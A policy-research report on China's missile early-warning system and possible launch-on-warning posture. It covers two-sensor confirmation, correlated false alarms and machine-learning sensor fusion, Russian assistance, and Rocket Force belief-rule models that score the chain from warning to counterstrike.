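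Richter and Tom observe that Chinese texts on false alarms mostly propose technical remedies, such as better filtering, and rarely propose procedures or political restraints. They infer, partly from Chinese optimism about AI, that China would rather reduce false alarms with technology than accept rules that slow its response.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The United States, like China, wants to be able to respond quickly, including by launching before impact, and it still has the two-sensor rule. The security measures that the Rocket Force director removed may have had nothing to do with checking sensors.

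Fusion does not rule out separate confirmation either, as Richter and Tom acknowledge. In 1980 NORAD analysed the data from all its sensors together and sent the results to the other command posts, which could compare them with their direct feeds. The American system thus had both a combined assessment and two-sensor confirmation. Most of the Chinese fusion papers are also more about missile defence than about a launch decision.

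The lack of published safeguards is the weakest part of the argument, because launch rules are secret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China has a two-sensor rule and, if it does, a 5% chance that a public text would reveal it. Finding no such text would then lower the probability that the rule exists from 50% to about 49%.

A little evidence also points the other way. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* includes the condition that China must have truly established that an enemy has launched. This requires some kind of verification, but the book does not specify which sensors should provide it. Cheng considers a two-sensor requirement one of China's options and is uncertain how much verification China will demand.

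The evidence supports Richter and Tom's conclusion better than their summary. In the summary, they write that China's posture "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards". In the conclusion, they write that China does not seem to be pursuing robust requirements of this kind as a strategic priority, and that the matter is difficult to assess with high confidence.

They name three signs that would point the other way:

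- Fused results only advise or support a decision and are not the basis for using nuclear weapons.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- China's leaders or political commentators talk more about the risk of false alarms.

Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese writing today. Outsiders could most easily observe the last sign, while evidence of the first would probably stay secret. The separate algorithms may be less rare than Richter and Tom suggest, because decision-level fusion, which several Chinese papers use, starts from a separate classification for each sensor. These classifications could be used for a two-sensor check, but the papers do not show that an officer would see them.

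### How often two sensors err together

Suppose that a satellite system produces ten false alarms a year and a radar system produces two, each lasting ten minutes. If they are unrelated, a radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm only if it starts within ten minutes before or after it. That gives a window of 20 minutes for each satellite alarm, or 200 minutes a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of double alarms is:

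2 × 200 / 525,600 = 0.00076 a year, or one in about 1,300 years

For an American intercontinental missile, the software would look for the radar detection more than ten minutes after the satellite's. This moves the time window but does not change its length, so chance matches would be just as rare. Requiring the radar track to fit the path predicted from the satellite data would make them even rarer.

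Now suppose that 1% of the satellite false alarms have a cause that also triggers the radar channel. At ten satellite false alarms a year, this would produce an average of one double alarm every ten years, about 130 times as many as chance alone. Engineers would have to limit shared causes to about one in 13,000 satellite false alarms to make the resulting double alarms as rare as those that occur by chance.

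Operators of a real system would have difficulty showing that it meets even the 1% level. With ten satellite false alarms a year, they would need 30 years without a double alarm to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those false alarms become double alarms.

Some shared causes are physical. An aurora can confuse both infrared sensors and radars, and a research rocket has a hot plume and also returns an echo. Other shared causes are in the equipment, such as a common clock or a message processor like the one that failed in 1980. Cueing, in which the radar is pointed using the satellite's report, can also make the two sensors' errors coincide. If the radar lowers its detection threshold in that patch of sky, it becomes more likely to mistake noise for a warhead just when the satellite is wrong. A 1% chance of such a mistake after each satellite false alarm is enough to produce the double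 alarm every ten years.

Machine learning can add shared causes of error. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that simulated training data depend on intelligence about an adversary's missiles, so wrong intelligence will bias the training. If one simulator generates both the missile plumes and the radar echoes used for training, the same wrong assumption can cause errors in both the satellite and radar models, even though the sensors rely on different physics.

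A single model that reads both sensors may have a worse problem. In simulated attacks, nearly every plume has a matching radar track, so the model can learn that a strong plume is enough and give the radar little weight. Its false-alarm rate could then be close to the satellite's rate of ten a year. Developers can test for this by giving the model recordings of real glare with radar data that show an empty sky. If the score stays high, the model is not using the radar as a check.

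### Keeping one assessment per sensor

A warning system can combine sensor data and still require confirmation by two independent sensors. One design runs three models, one on satellite data alone, one on radar data alone and one on both. The combined model can refine the missile's track and flag weak signals. But the system treats an attack as confirmed only if the satellite and radar models each exceed their own threshold, however high the combined model's score.

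The two single-sensor models should have separate training data and, ideally, separate software and development teams. NORAD did something similar in June 1980, when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software after the second false alarm. Each warning should also carry a record of which sensor detected what, and when. Before 1980 NORAD could not see what it was transmitting to the other posts. It then added a display of these transmissions and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.

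Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack makes missed attacks more likely. If the satellite misses 2% of missiles and the radar independently misses 5%, the system will fail to confirm about 7% of them. This is a significant drawback when only one missile is launched, but it hardly matters in an attack by a hundred missiles, unless jamming or a software fault hides all of them from one sensor.

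The officers on duty also need access to the raw data. Falcone and colleagues imagine an American sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to judge a warning and can no longer check it because new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. They expect operators to trust such tools too much. Because attacks are so rare, a system reporting "no attack" is right nearly every time, and that record is weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual signal.

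Access to direct sensor displays may not be enough. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project emphasises that officers in 1980 gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers while their direct sensor displays showed no attack. If the screen had shown an AI-generated assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled whether an attack was under way, since NORAD might not have known how the software reached its assessment. Officers would therefore need a written procedure for when the sensors disagree, including authority to stop the alert.

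For that, the display has to distinguish a radar that has found nothing from one that cannot yet detect the target. After a satellite alert about a launch from Montana, the radar's entry would read "not yet in view" for more than ten minutes. Throughout that time, the combined score could be 0.99 based on satellite data alone.

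## Russian help with China's early-warning system

On 3 October 2019, Vladimir Putin announced at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign-policy conference in Sochi, that Russia was helping China create a missile warning system. TASS's *Russia helping China to create early missile warning system, says Putin* quotes him as calling this "a very serious thing" and reports him saying that only the United States and Russia had such systems. He doubted that the help was much of a secret, since it would come out anyway.

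The next day the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to say when the system would be operational, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Hails Special Relationship With China Amid Missile System Cooperation*. He said only that Russia's "special relations" with China extended to the most sensitive areas of defence. China's Foreign Ministry, on holiday for National Day, did not immediately comment.

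Neither Putin nor Peskov said what Russia was supplying. The help could take several forms, some of which would leave China much more dependent on Russia than others.

| Form of help | What China would receive | If Russia stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Advice, designs, training | China would keep what it had learned |
| Software | Programs to plan or run the system | The programs would still work, but China might lose updates |
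| Live warning data | Reports from Russian sensors during an attack | China would lose the reports at once |
| A joint system | Shared sensors, command centres or procedures | China would lose part of its own warning system |

There is reasonable evidence that Russia sold China advice and software, but almost none that it shares live warning data with China or is building a joint warning system with it.

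### The $60 million software contract

The most specific report is Felgenhauer's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China* (2019), published a week after Putin's speech. It describes at least one contract, reportedly worth $60 million, to develop software for a future Chinese warning network. Felgenhauer cites the 6 October issue of the Russian business newspaper *Vedomosti* but doesn't name the contractor.

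The most likely contractor is Vympel, whose chief executive, Sergei Boyev, is also the chief designer of Russia's own warning system. In a 2019 interview with the Russian International Affairs Council, the Russian arms-control researcher Dmitry Stefanovich said that Boyev had confirmed Vympel's involvement in "missile early warning system simulations". TASS's *Russia achieves certain success in helping China set up its missile attack* (2020) reports that Boyev spoke in August 2020 of work "under the contracts signed".

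Simulation software helps engineers plan a warning network before they build it. It generates thousands of possible attacks, calculates the path of each missile and works out when each planned satellite or radar could first detect it. The engineers can then move or turn a radar, run the attacks again and compare how much warning each layout gives for every likely launch site and target. Stefanovich thinks Vympel may have been comparing possible designs for the whole Chinese system in this way.

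A working system also needs software to process the sensors' reports and send warnings to command centres, and the contract may have covered some of this. But Felgenhauer, Stefanovich and Boyev don't mention machine learning in connection with the contract, and the work doesn't require it. Engineers can write both kinds of program using equations of motion and fixed rules, as they did for decades. So the contract is not evidence that Russia helped China apply AI to missile warning.

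The $60 million price would pay for 200 engineers for five years if each cost $60,000 a year. That is enough for a serious software project but far too little for a national network of radars and satellites.

### Advice, parts and a catalogue of space objects

Stefanovich concluded in 2019 that Russia's help was probably limited to advice. China had reportedly asked several times to study Russia's experience. A Russian general, Evgeny Buzhinsky, had mentioned at a conference in May that the two countries planned to cooperate, five months before Putin did. As far as Stefanovich could tell, the two sides were still studying what form the cooperation should take. If Russia did deliver hardware, Stefanovich expected it to be ground radars or, more likely, individual radar parts, because Russia had nearly finished its own radar network but not its satellites.

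Trenin (2019), in *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?*, thought Russia would help China build or upgrade radars, satellites and data analysis centres, but would not sell it a complete system. Trenin, who then directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, inferred this from the little information that was public and cited no contract. Dahlgren (2019), in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System*, noted that the details were unknown.

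Boyev's remarks to TASS in August 2020 are the best evidence of what happened next, because he was involved in the work. He said Russia was working on elements of the Chinese system, particularly "space control", and had achieved some results. But he also said that it was too early to speak of a full system, that the preliminary studies were unfinished, and that the pandemic had slowed everything down. This modest account is fairly credible, since a contractor at an arms fair has reason to exaggerate progress.

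"Space control" here probably means tracking objects in orbit. A better catalogue of their orbits could help China avoid false alarms like the one an old rocket body set off in the United States in 1979. It could also help China aim weapons at other countries' satellites.

Russia had less to offer on warning satellites. Felgenhauer reports that Russia had planned to have ten Tundra satellites in orbit by 2020 but had launched only three, the latest a week before Putin's speech. It had already retired the unreliable Soviet satellites that the Tundras were meant to replace. The defence ministry was suing the space company RKK Energia, partly for failing to get Tundra production going. Hendrickx writes in *EKS* that the ministry had awarded the main contract for the new satellites in March 2002, so Russia had taken 17 years to launch three. China launched TJS-5, probably a warning satellite,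 three months after Putin's speech.

Russia had few working satellites, but it had decades of experience watching American missile fields from space. Soviet and Russian recordings of real launches and false alarms could be more useful to Chinese engineers training a neural network than the software in the contract. No public source reports that Russia gave China any of these recordings.

### What Russia gains

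Vassily Kashin, a Russian specialist on the Chinese military, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) that Russia risks almost nothing by helping. In a conflict with China, Russia would worry most about Chinese ground troops and short- and intermediate-range missiles, and a warning system strengthens neither. In return, Russia earns money, strengthens its ties with an important partner and creates problems for the United States.

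This is mostly convincing, but Russia still takes some risk. A radar placed to detect American missiles coming in over Siberia could also detect Russian ones, and a Chinese infrared satellite with the right view could see a launch from Russia. Trenin accepts that China would gain an advantage over Russia if the friendship soured, but considers that advantage small.

Felgenhauer emphasises the commercial motive. If China also bought Russia's new S-500 missile-defence system, Russia could earn billions and influence how China's warning and defence networks fit together. But Baev (2026) finds in *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership* that Beijing has shown no interest in buying it.

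### Sharing live warning data

Live data from Russia could help China more than any software, because many American missiles would pass over Russian territory. If Russia had a radar in northeastern Siberia, about 4,000 km from Beijing and directly under the path of a missile from Montana, the missile would rise above that radar's horizon between seven and eight minutes after launch. It would take about 15 minutes to rise above the horizon of a radar in Heilongjiang. Beijing would therefore have about 24 minutes left when the first radar report arrived, instead of 17. The actual gain would depend on where Russia's stations are and which way they face.

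An earlier radar report would also reduce the time needed for two-sensor confirmation. But Chinese leaders would have to trust a foreign government's data in a decision about nuclear war. Russia could withhold the data, or its radars could be out of action. Baev notes that Ukrainian strikes have hit several of Russia's strategic radar sites.

Kashin thought sharing early-warning data would benefit both countries. China would receive data from stations in northern Russia, and Russia from stations in southern and southeastern China. But he described this as a possible future step, most likely after China's own system was running. Felgenhauer reported no immediate plans for a joint network, and Trenin saw no integration of the two countries' military systems. Stefanovich thought the two countries might work on data-exchange protocols, the technical rules that would let one country's computers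 read the other's reports. That would be a necessary first step, but no source shows that they took it.

Stefanovich points out that Russia and China notify each other of certain ballistic missile launches under a 2010 agreement. Such notices can prevent a false alarm, because the other side knows that the missile is a test. They contain no sensor data and would be of no use in an American attack.

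### Exercises and a joint missile-defence project

The two armed forces have also practised missile defence together. Kashin describes the early exercises as computer simulations. Such exercises can use invented missiles, so neither side needs access to the other's real warning data. In 2019 Stefanovich expected the third round soon. If the Chinese defence ministry's numbering refers to the same series, that round took place on Russian territory in December 2025. Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025) adds that the two countries had held talks on missile defence and strategic stability the month before.

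*Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026) counts 97 joint military exercises between China and Russia since 2003, including computer simulations, so three rounds are few. Missile defence may be too sensitive to practise often, but the long gap before the third round does not suggest that the two countries were merging their warning systems.

The strongest evidence of joint development concerns interceptors. On 9 July 2026, *Shooting Starlink*, an investigation by The Insider with *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, described leaked documents from secret Russian-Chinese meetings in 2023. They include a ten-page protocol, signed in Moscow on 5 June 2023, on jointly developing an air- and missile-defence system. The system is meant to intercept medium-range ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 4,000 km, as well as hypersonic missiles at altitudes of up to 40 km. The first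 phase covers research on missile design, combined command and control of ground, air and electronic-warfare forces, and automated control of missiles.

Flight records support the documents' authenticity. Nine of the 16 Chinese delegates named in the protocol flew to Moscow on a single booking on the first day of the talks. How far the project got is less certain. The Insider writes that the delegation left with an arms contract, but also that the protocol scheduled a draft contract for August 2023 and contract talks for the end of that year. The documents do not cover later events, but several participants kept travelling between the two countries into 2025.

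As The Insider describes it, the protocol does not cover early-warning sensors or the exchange of warning data. The closest link to sensors is the Chinese delegation's visit to the Tikhomirov institute near Moscow, which designs radars for fighters and parts for air-defence systems, but the protocol gives no details of the visit. The article mentions early-warning radars only in the reporters' remark that Russia had long kept such technology to itself. Lrytas' *Slaptas Rusijos ir Kinijos projektas pribloškė ekspertus* (2026), a Lithuanian summary of *Der Spiegel*'s account, likewise describes command-and-control equipment and a highly manoeuvrable interceptor.

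A missile-defence system of this kind would benefit from early warning, particularly if it had to hit its targets soon after launch. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute thinks early interception is the aim. But the protocol concerns the last phase of flight, when a radar near the target can track the incoming missile itself. The project also appears to be separate from the early-warning work because the Russian delegates came from the arms exporter Rosoboronexport and the air-defence companies Almaz-Antey and NPO Almaz, not from Vympel.

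The one useful hint about AI in the leaked papers is a Chinese military researcher's proposal that Russia supply battlefield experience with attack drones while China supplied AI and mass production. Drones are very different from missile warning, but the proposal suggests that China sees itself as the stronger partner in AI. If so, it would have little reason to buy machine-learning software from Russia.

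There is much less evidence for a joint warning system. Hamilton and Stent list missile warning among the two countries' joint development projects, but write that there is "no evidence of advanced cooperation" on China's early-warning system. Baev similarly finds no material sign of advanced cooperation apart from the exercises. These findings are not independent, because Hamilton and Stent draw heavily on papers written for the same US-funded project, and their passage on warning closely follows Baev's. In November 2026 a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission told Russia's defence minister that the two militaries should "explore new areas of cooperation", according to Global Times' *China-Russia military ties advance with significant progress in high-level exchanges* (2026). His statement is too vague to be evidence for or against a joint warning system.

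### How much China's sensors owe to Russia

China had warning sensors well before Putin's announcement, including the first radar array at Yiyuan and probably the satellite TJS-2. Dahlgren wrote in 2019 that China had several long-range radars but no nationwide warning system. Russian advice on how to connect them would have addressed that gap.

The dates do not completely rule out earlier Russian help, since Russia may have begun helping before it announced its role. Kashin suspects that the Russian leadership disclosed the cooperation because it could no longer keep it secret. China also built its second Yiyuan array after November 2019, so Russian engineers could have contributed to that one.

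However, the sensors do not appear to be Russian. Baev finds that China's large phased-array radars do not resemble Russia's Voronezh radars. This contradicts Defense Mirror's *Chinese Missile Early Warning System-with Russian Help- May be Nearing Completion* (2020), which describes the Chinese system as based on Voronezh radars and Tundra satellites. The article also quotes a commentary in China's *Global Times* acknowledging Russian help, but the quoted sentence only paraphrases Putin's announcement. Baev's comparison is more persuasive on the radars, and Russia could hardly spare any satellites when it had only three of its own.

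Baev also points to China's lead in space, with 91 launches in 2025 against Russia's 17. That lead makes China less likely to need Russian satellites now, but it is weak evidence of how much Russia taught China around 2019.

Software is harder to trace than hardware, since a satellite photograph can show the shape of a radar but not who wrote the program that processes its echoes. Russian code or advice could be in use throughout the Chinese network without leaving the kind of physical evidence Baev looked for, and Baev accepts that cooperation may go further than open sources confirm. Most likely, China designed and built its own sensors, while Russia helped plan how they should work together and supplied some of the software. The public record doesn't show whether that help saved China a few months or several years.

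## Rocket Force models of the chain from warning to launch

Chinese engineers have built models of how the parts of a warning system should work together. The models that also cover a counterattack come from the Rocket Force University of Engineering in Xi'an. According to its guide for doctoral applicants, *2020年攻读博士学位研究生招生简章* (2019), the university is the only military college in China that trains command and technical staff for the strategic missile force. Its researchers treat early-warning counterstrike as a system whose performance they can measure.

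### Four papers in four years

Guo Xiaochuan was the lead author of the two earliest papers. *Construction of Missile Early-Warning and Counter-attack System and Effectiveness Evaluation* appeared in December 2016, and *DoDAF and RIMER Based Effectiveness Evaluation of Early-Warning and Counter-Attack Combat System* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) followed six months later. Both describe the whole combat system and then rate its effectiveness.

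The later papers cover parts of the same problem. In July 2019, Meng Yanlei, Chen Guiming and Han Runfan published *Contribution Rate Assessment of Equipment System Capability in Early Warning Counter Attack Combat*, on how much equipment contributes to the outcome of a counterstrike. In August 2020, Sun Zhipeng, Chen and Gao Weigang published a set of indicators for the warning information a counterstrike depends on.

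Outsiders know most about the 2017 paper, in which Guo and colleagues drew on historical experience, test data and expert knowledge and demonstrated their method on one example. Their abstract includes no scores or indicators. Cheng quotes the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers on the advantages of the posture but reports no scores from them. Even a published score would reveal little about China's real forces, because a worked example can use invented equipment.

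### Drawing the system

Guo and colleagues first defined what they were rating. They used the US Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF), a template for describing military systems through linked diagrams and tables called views. Each view covers one aspect of the system. They used views to analyse the military requirements, combat missions, operational activities, capabilities and weapons.

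For example, if the mission were to fire before the enemy's warheads land, the activities would include detecting the launch, tracking the warheads, informing the Central Military Commission, transmitting its order and firing. Each activity needs a capability, such as getting an alert to a command centre within four minutes, and each capability needs equipment, such as an infrared satellite. An engineer can use these links to find which activities would fail if the satellite were lost, or which have no equipment.

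DoDAF does no calculation itself, but it limits the calculation that follows, because analysts can only score what they have included. An activity diagram can easily have a branch where leaders judge the warning false and decide not to launch. If the analysts draw a single line from detection to launch, the later steps will omit that branch.

Some Chinese researchers used the American warning system as their example, in addition to the American template. The 2017 paper cites *Research on architecture modeling of the strategic early-warning system based on DoDAF* (2013) by Wang, Zou and colleagues, who used information about the American system to design their warning architecture. Yang, Wang and colleagues also took the American system as their example in *Effectiveness evaluation for strategy earlywarning information system based on cloud model* (2014). One of that paper's researchers worked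 at a command college of the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was called until 2016. The choice of example is understandable, since the United States publishes far more about its warning system than China does. Because of that choice, a detailed Chinese model of a warning chain may not describe Chinese equipment or procedures.

### How belief rules produce a score

Guo and colleagues did the evaluation with RIMER ("rule-base inference methodology using the evidential reasoning approach"), citing a 2006 paper by J. B. Yang and others for the method. RIMER is a general technique for making judgments from uncertain information, and another paper that Guo and colleagues cite applies evidential reasoning to environmental impact assessment.

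An ordinary expert system applies rules such as "if the warning time is long, the system is good". In a belief rule, the conclusion is spread over several grades. Here are two invented rules about the time left before impact when leaders receive a warning:

- If the warning time is short (12 minutes), believe "good" to a degree of 0.2 and "poor" to a degree of 0.8.
- If the warning time is long (32 minutes, about the whole flight from Montana to Beijing), believe "good" to a degree of 0.9 and "poor" to a degree of 0.1.

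Suppose leaders receive the warning only when a radar in Heilongjiang detects the warhead, which leaves about 17 minutes. The program **matches** this input to the rules. Seventeen minutes is a quarter of the way from 12 to 32, so it matches "long" to a degree of 0.25 and "short" to a degree of 0.75.

Next, the program **weights** the rules. If experts consider both rules equally important, the weights are the degrees of match, 0.75 and 0.25. When a rule has more than one condition, the program usually multiplies the matches. For example, if an input matches "long warning" at 0.8 and "high accuracy" at 0.5, its match with a rule that requires both is 0.4.

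The program then multiplies each rule's beliefs by its weight and leaves the rest open:

| Rule | Good | Poor | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning (weight 0.75) | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Long warning (weight 0.25) | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.750 |

Finally, it **combines** the rows with a relative of Dempster's rule, the method that several Chinese papers use to fuse sensor reports. "Good" gets support where both rules say "good", or where one says "good" and the other is open:

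good: (0.150 × 0.225) + (0.150 × 0.750) + (0.250 × 0.225) = 0.203

poor: (0.600 × 0.025) + (0.600 × 0.750) + (0.250 × 0.025) = 0.471

The program discards the contradictory combinations and shares out what both rules left open, so that the two beliefs add up to 1:

belief in "good" = 0.203 / (0.203 + 0.471) = 0.30

If "good" counts as 100 and "poor" as 0, the system scores 30. A plain weighted average of the rules would give 38, but the method gives extra influence to the rule that fits best, which lowers the score.

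Belief rules are also useful when data are missing. Gao, Zhang and Bi say weapon evaluation mixes exact figures, ranges, verbal judgments and gaps. Suppose leaders instead receive a satellite alert with 28 minutes left. The same two rules now give a score of 85. But if the experts were unsure about the long-warning rule and assigned only 0.7 to "good" and 0.1 to "poor", leaving 0.2 unknown, the result would be a range from 65 to 82, and a decision-maker would know that part of the rating was guesswork.

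### An expert system with adjustable weights

RIMER is an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people who know the subject. This is an older kind of AI than the deep networks in recent papers on decoys and gliders. Unlike most early expert systems, RIMER can also learn from test results. If tests showed that a system with 28 minutes of warning should score 70 points instead of 85, a program could lower the long-warning rule's belief in "good" from 0.9 to about 0.75. With many results, it would adjust all the beliefs and weights together to minimize the total error.

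A neural network learns in much the same way, but people usually can't interpret its internal weights. A general who disagrees with a belief-rule model can find the rule responsible and dispute the number in it. The model also needs less data because the experts' rules give it a sensible starting point.

One drawback is that the number of rules grows very quickly. If every combination of conditions has its own rule, six indicators with three levels each need 729 rules, and ten need 59,049. No panel of experts could think carefully about so many. Zhang, Guo (a different Guo) and colleagues (2022) work on a smaller rule base for this kind of evaluation in *Operational effectiveness evaluation based on the reduced conjunctive belief rule base*. The need to keep the rule base small also gives analysts a reason to leave out indicators that seem secondary.

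There is also very little data on early-warning counterstrike to learn from. China can measure how often its missiles launch successfully or how quickly a radar reports a test flight. But no country has ever launched a nuclear counterattack on warning, so there is no real outcome to check the rules for the whole operation against. Those rules have to come mainly from expert judgment, so the score will largely reflect what the experts already believed.

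### What a speed score rewards

The 2017 abstract does not mention false alarms, leaders' deliberation or a decision not to launch. This is only weak evidence that the full model omits them, since an abstract leaves out most details and false alarms could easily come under a heading such as "accuracy" or "reliability". The 2020 paper is the most likely to cover false alarms because it is about the quality of warning information. But its measure of accuracy might include only how closely the system estimates where a warhead will land, and not how often it reports warheads that don't exist.

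The definition of early-warning counterstrike is a stronger reason to suspect a gap. According to Cheng, the Rocket Force papers generally define it as a response to an enemy's first strike. If so, the enemy has already attacked when the operation begins, and the definition excludes a launch on a false alarm. An evaluation based on it would test the system only on real attacks.

That choice can change which system looks better. Suppose again that satellites alone miss 2% of missiles and a two-sensor rule misses about 7%. In 100 simulated attacks by a single missile, the satellite system would succeed 98 times and the two-sensor system 93 times, so the satellite system would look better. But these simulations would leave out peacetime false alarms. Over ten years, the satellites might produce 100 false alarms, almost none of which both sensors would confirm.

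The two invented rules lead to the same problem:

| When leaders receive a warning | Minutes left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| When radar detects the warhead | 17 | 30 |
| When satellites detect the launch | 28 | 85 |
| When either sensor reports | 28 | 85 |
| Only when both sensors agree | 17 | 30 |

A contribution rate, the quantity in the title of the 2019 paper, measures how much worse the whole system would do without one part. One simple version divides the drop in score by the full score. If either sensor can trigger a warning, removing the satellites lowers the score from 85 to 30, so their contribution rate is 65%. Removing the radar changes nothing, so its rate is zero. Under a two-sensor rule, the radar's rate would be negative. The radar is there to catch the satellites' mistakes, but a model that counts only minutes leaves out that benefit.

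An extra indicator would help only if it had enough weight. Suppose the analysts also score resistance to false alarms, giving 90 to the system that needs both sensors and 20 to the one that needs either. With speed and resistance weighted equally, the two-sensor system scores higher, 60 to 52.5. If speed counts for 60%, it scores lower, 54 to 59. The order changes when speed has a weight of 56%, and the mathematics gives the experts no basis for choosing a weight above or below that figure.

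A faster satellite alert can give leaders more time to check it, so it matters a great deal whether the model stops the clock at the warning or at the launch. In the table, the clock stops when leaders receive a warning, and they can use the time left. If it stopped at launch, the same scoring rules would penalise them for using that time. Six minutes of deliberation after a satellite alert would leave 22 minutes and lower the score from 85 to 57. If leaders decided not to launch, the system would score 20, the lowest possible, even if the alarm was false and their decision had prevented a nuclear war.

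The language Guo and colleagues use suggests that they think of success as a launch. Cheng reports that they credit early-warning counterstrike with improving rapid response and with letting missile forces avoid the "passive" position of striking back only after nuclear explosions. An engineer could use the same tools to include restraint by adding false-alarm scenarios and giving the highest grade to holding fire in them.

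### Advocacy, commission or academic exercise

All the quoted descriptions favour the posture. Guo and colleagues call it an important support for active defence, China's doctrine of fighting back actively once an enemy has attacked. Meng and colleagues describe it as an important form of combat still in development and, in Cheng's translation, as "an effective military strategic activity". Sun and colleagues call it a "new form" of active defence. (Cheng's text dates this phrase to 2019, but the footnote points to the 2020 paper.)

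Cheng counts three of the papers as research "advocating for early warning capabilities". That describes their tone fairly, but they are mainly evaluations. Researchers usually begin a technical paper by explaining why the subject is important, and those at a Rocket Force university are unlikely to argue against giving the force a new mission. Advocacy would be easier to see in a paper that compared launching before impact with hiding more missiles or putting more of them on submarines. Guo's remark about the passive position touches on that comparison but doesn't examine the drawbacks of launching early.

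The methods were also common in Chinese military engineering at the time. *System construction and modeling of command and control system index* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018), from the same university, builds a set of indicators for command systems and illustrates it with an example. *Evidential network-based evaluation method of contribution to weapon system-of-systems* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses belief rules based on expert experience to calculate contribution rates for a foreign military's island landing. A researcher trained in these methods could apply them to early-warning counterstrike without instruction from superiors.

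Still, *Review of the evaluation methods of equipment’s contribution rate to system-of-systems* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes contribution rates as very important for justifying new equipment projects, so the 2019 Rocket Force paper could have helped someone argue for a satellite or a communications link. Four papers between December 2016 and August 2020 also look more like a sustained project than a single student's exercise. However, Cheng mentions no customer for the work, and China had already built at least one large warning radar before the series began. The papers are most likely academic work by people who took the value of the mission for granted. They show that officers and engineers at the university could openly study a launch before impact, but they are much weaker evidence that the Rocket Force had adopted that option.

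Some models of this kind end in advice about command. In *Supernetwork modeling and structure analyzing for warning combat system* (2018), Xu, Li and colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology represented missions, activities, capabilities and weapons as a network and looked for gaps and duplication. They recommended breaking with the traditional tree-shaped command structure, in which reports climb one level at a time, and giving priority to support forces built mainly around satellite communications. Their advice concerns warning operations in general and is not a proposal for faster nuclear launches. But in a nuclear system, someone at each level of command can stop a false alarm, and a network model that measures only how well information flows would count those levels as delays.

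Work on evaluating warning systems continued after the 2020 paper, including at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Support Capability Assessment of Early-warning Combat System-of-systems*, again used contribution rates, but modelled the warning network as changing over time instead of fixed. This suits missile warning well, because a radar that contributes nothing in the fourth minute of an attack may be the best sensor by the fifteenth. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that such assessments can differ from real results. Exercises can reveal some of those differences for air defence. They can also test the equipment and crews needed for a nuclear counterstrike, but the people who have to decide whether to launch one know that it is an exercise.

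## Whether China has adopted an early-warning counterstrike posture

China has built sensors and silos that would suit an early-warning counterstrike, and its missile force has practised rapid launches. But the government has never announced that it would fire before enemy warheads explode, and foreign analysts disagree about whether it has decided to. Part of the disagreement is over whether they are judging capability or posture. A capability is the equipment and training needed to launch on warning, while a posture also includes the plans, standing orders and alert levels that make such a launch an expected response. There is fairly good public evidence that China is acquiring the capability, but analysts mostly have to infer the posture.

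### Four Chinese texts

| Year | Text | Publisher | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *The Science of Military Strategy* | Academy of Military Science | A description of counterattacking before enemy warheads explode |
| 2015 | White paper on military strategy | State Council Information Office | A pledge to "improve strategic early warning" |
| 2020 | *The Science of Military Strategy* | National Defense University | A call for high alertness and a quick launch once the order comes |
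| 2025 | White paper on arms control | State Council Information Office | Early warning and rapid response in a list of improvements |

The white papers set out government policy. The two books are by military scholars, whose views the leadership may or may not share.

Only the 2013 book describes an early-warning counterstrike, and it says China "can" carry one out, not that it will. In the translation that Cheng quotes, the option applies "when the conditions are present". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) uses "ripe" instead of "present". The conditions were not met in 2013, so the scholars were describing a future option. China then had no known infrared warning satellite, and its first large radar array at Yiyuan was either new or unfinished.

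The 2015 white paper was the first to mention strategic early warning for China's nuclear forces. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, considered three possible meanings. China might want satellites and radars like those of the United States and Russia, which would let it launch on warning. It might want them for missile defence. Or it might only mean watching for signs that an enemy was mobilising for war. China has since built the satellites and radars, so it probably meant more than watching for mobilisation. But they are only weak evidence for launch on warning over missile defence, because missile defence needs them too.

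White papers had also mentioned "rapid response" since 2004. Zhao notes that this could mean launching on warning, or retaliating sooner after an attack instead of waiting days or a week. The 2019 defence white paper repeated the early-warning pledge without settling the matter.

The press of the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, published the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. Richter and Tom cite this publisher, but Cheng attributes the book to the Academy of Military Science. The university has its own series of textbooks under the same title.

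Cheng writes that the 2020 edition "removes mention" of early-warning counterstrike, and she infers that China wants greater readiness without committing itself to launch before impact. She may be right, but the omission is weak evidence because different scholars at a different institution wrote the 2020 book and may never have had such a passage to remove.

Foreign analysts have misread an omission before. Some suspected a change of policy when China's 2013 defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, replied that the paper had a new format and did not cover nuclear policy in full. The 2015 white paper included the pledge again.

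The 2020 textbook calls for a "relatively high alert state at ordinary times", which is stronger than the "moderate level of alert" in China's April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The textbook also calls for missiles that can launch soon after an order, but this ability is useful whether the order comes before or after incoming warheads explode.

China's most recent full statement of policy is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). In it, the government says it is improving strategic early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces. It also repeats its no-first-use pledge and commits to "striking only after being attacked".

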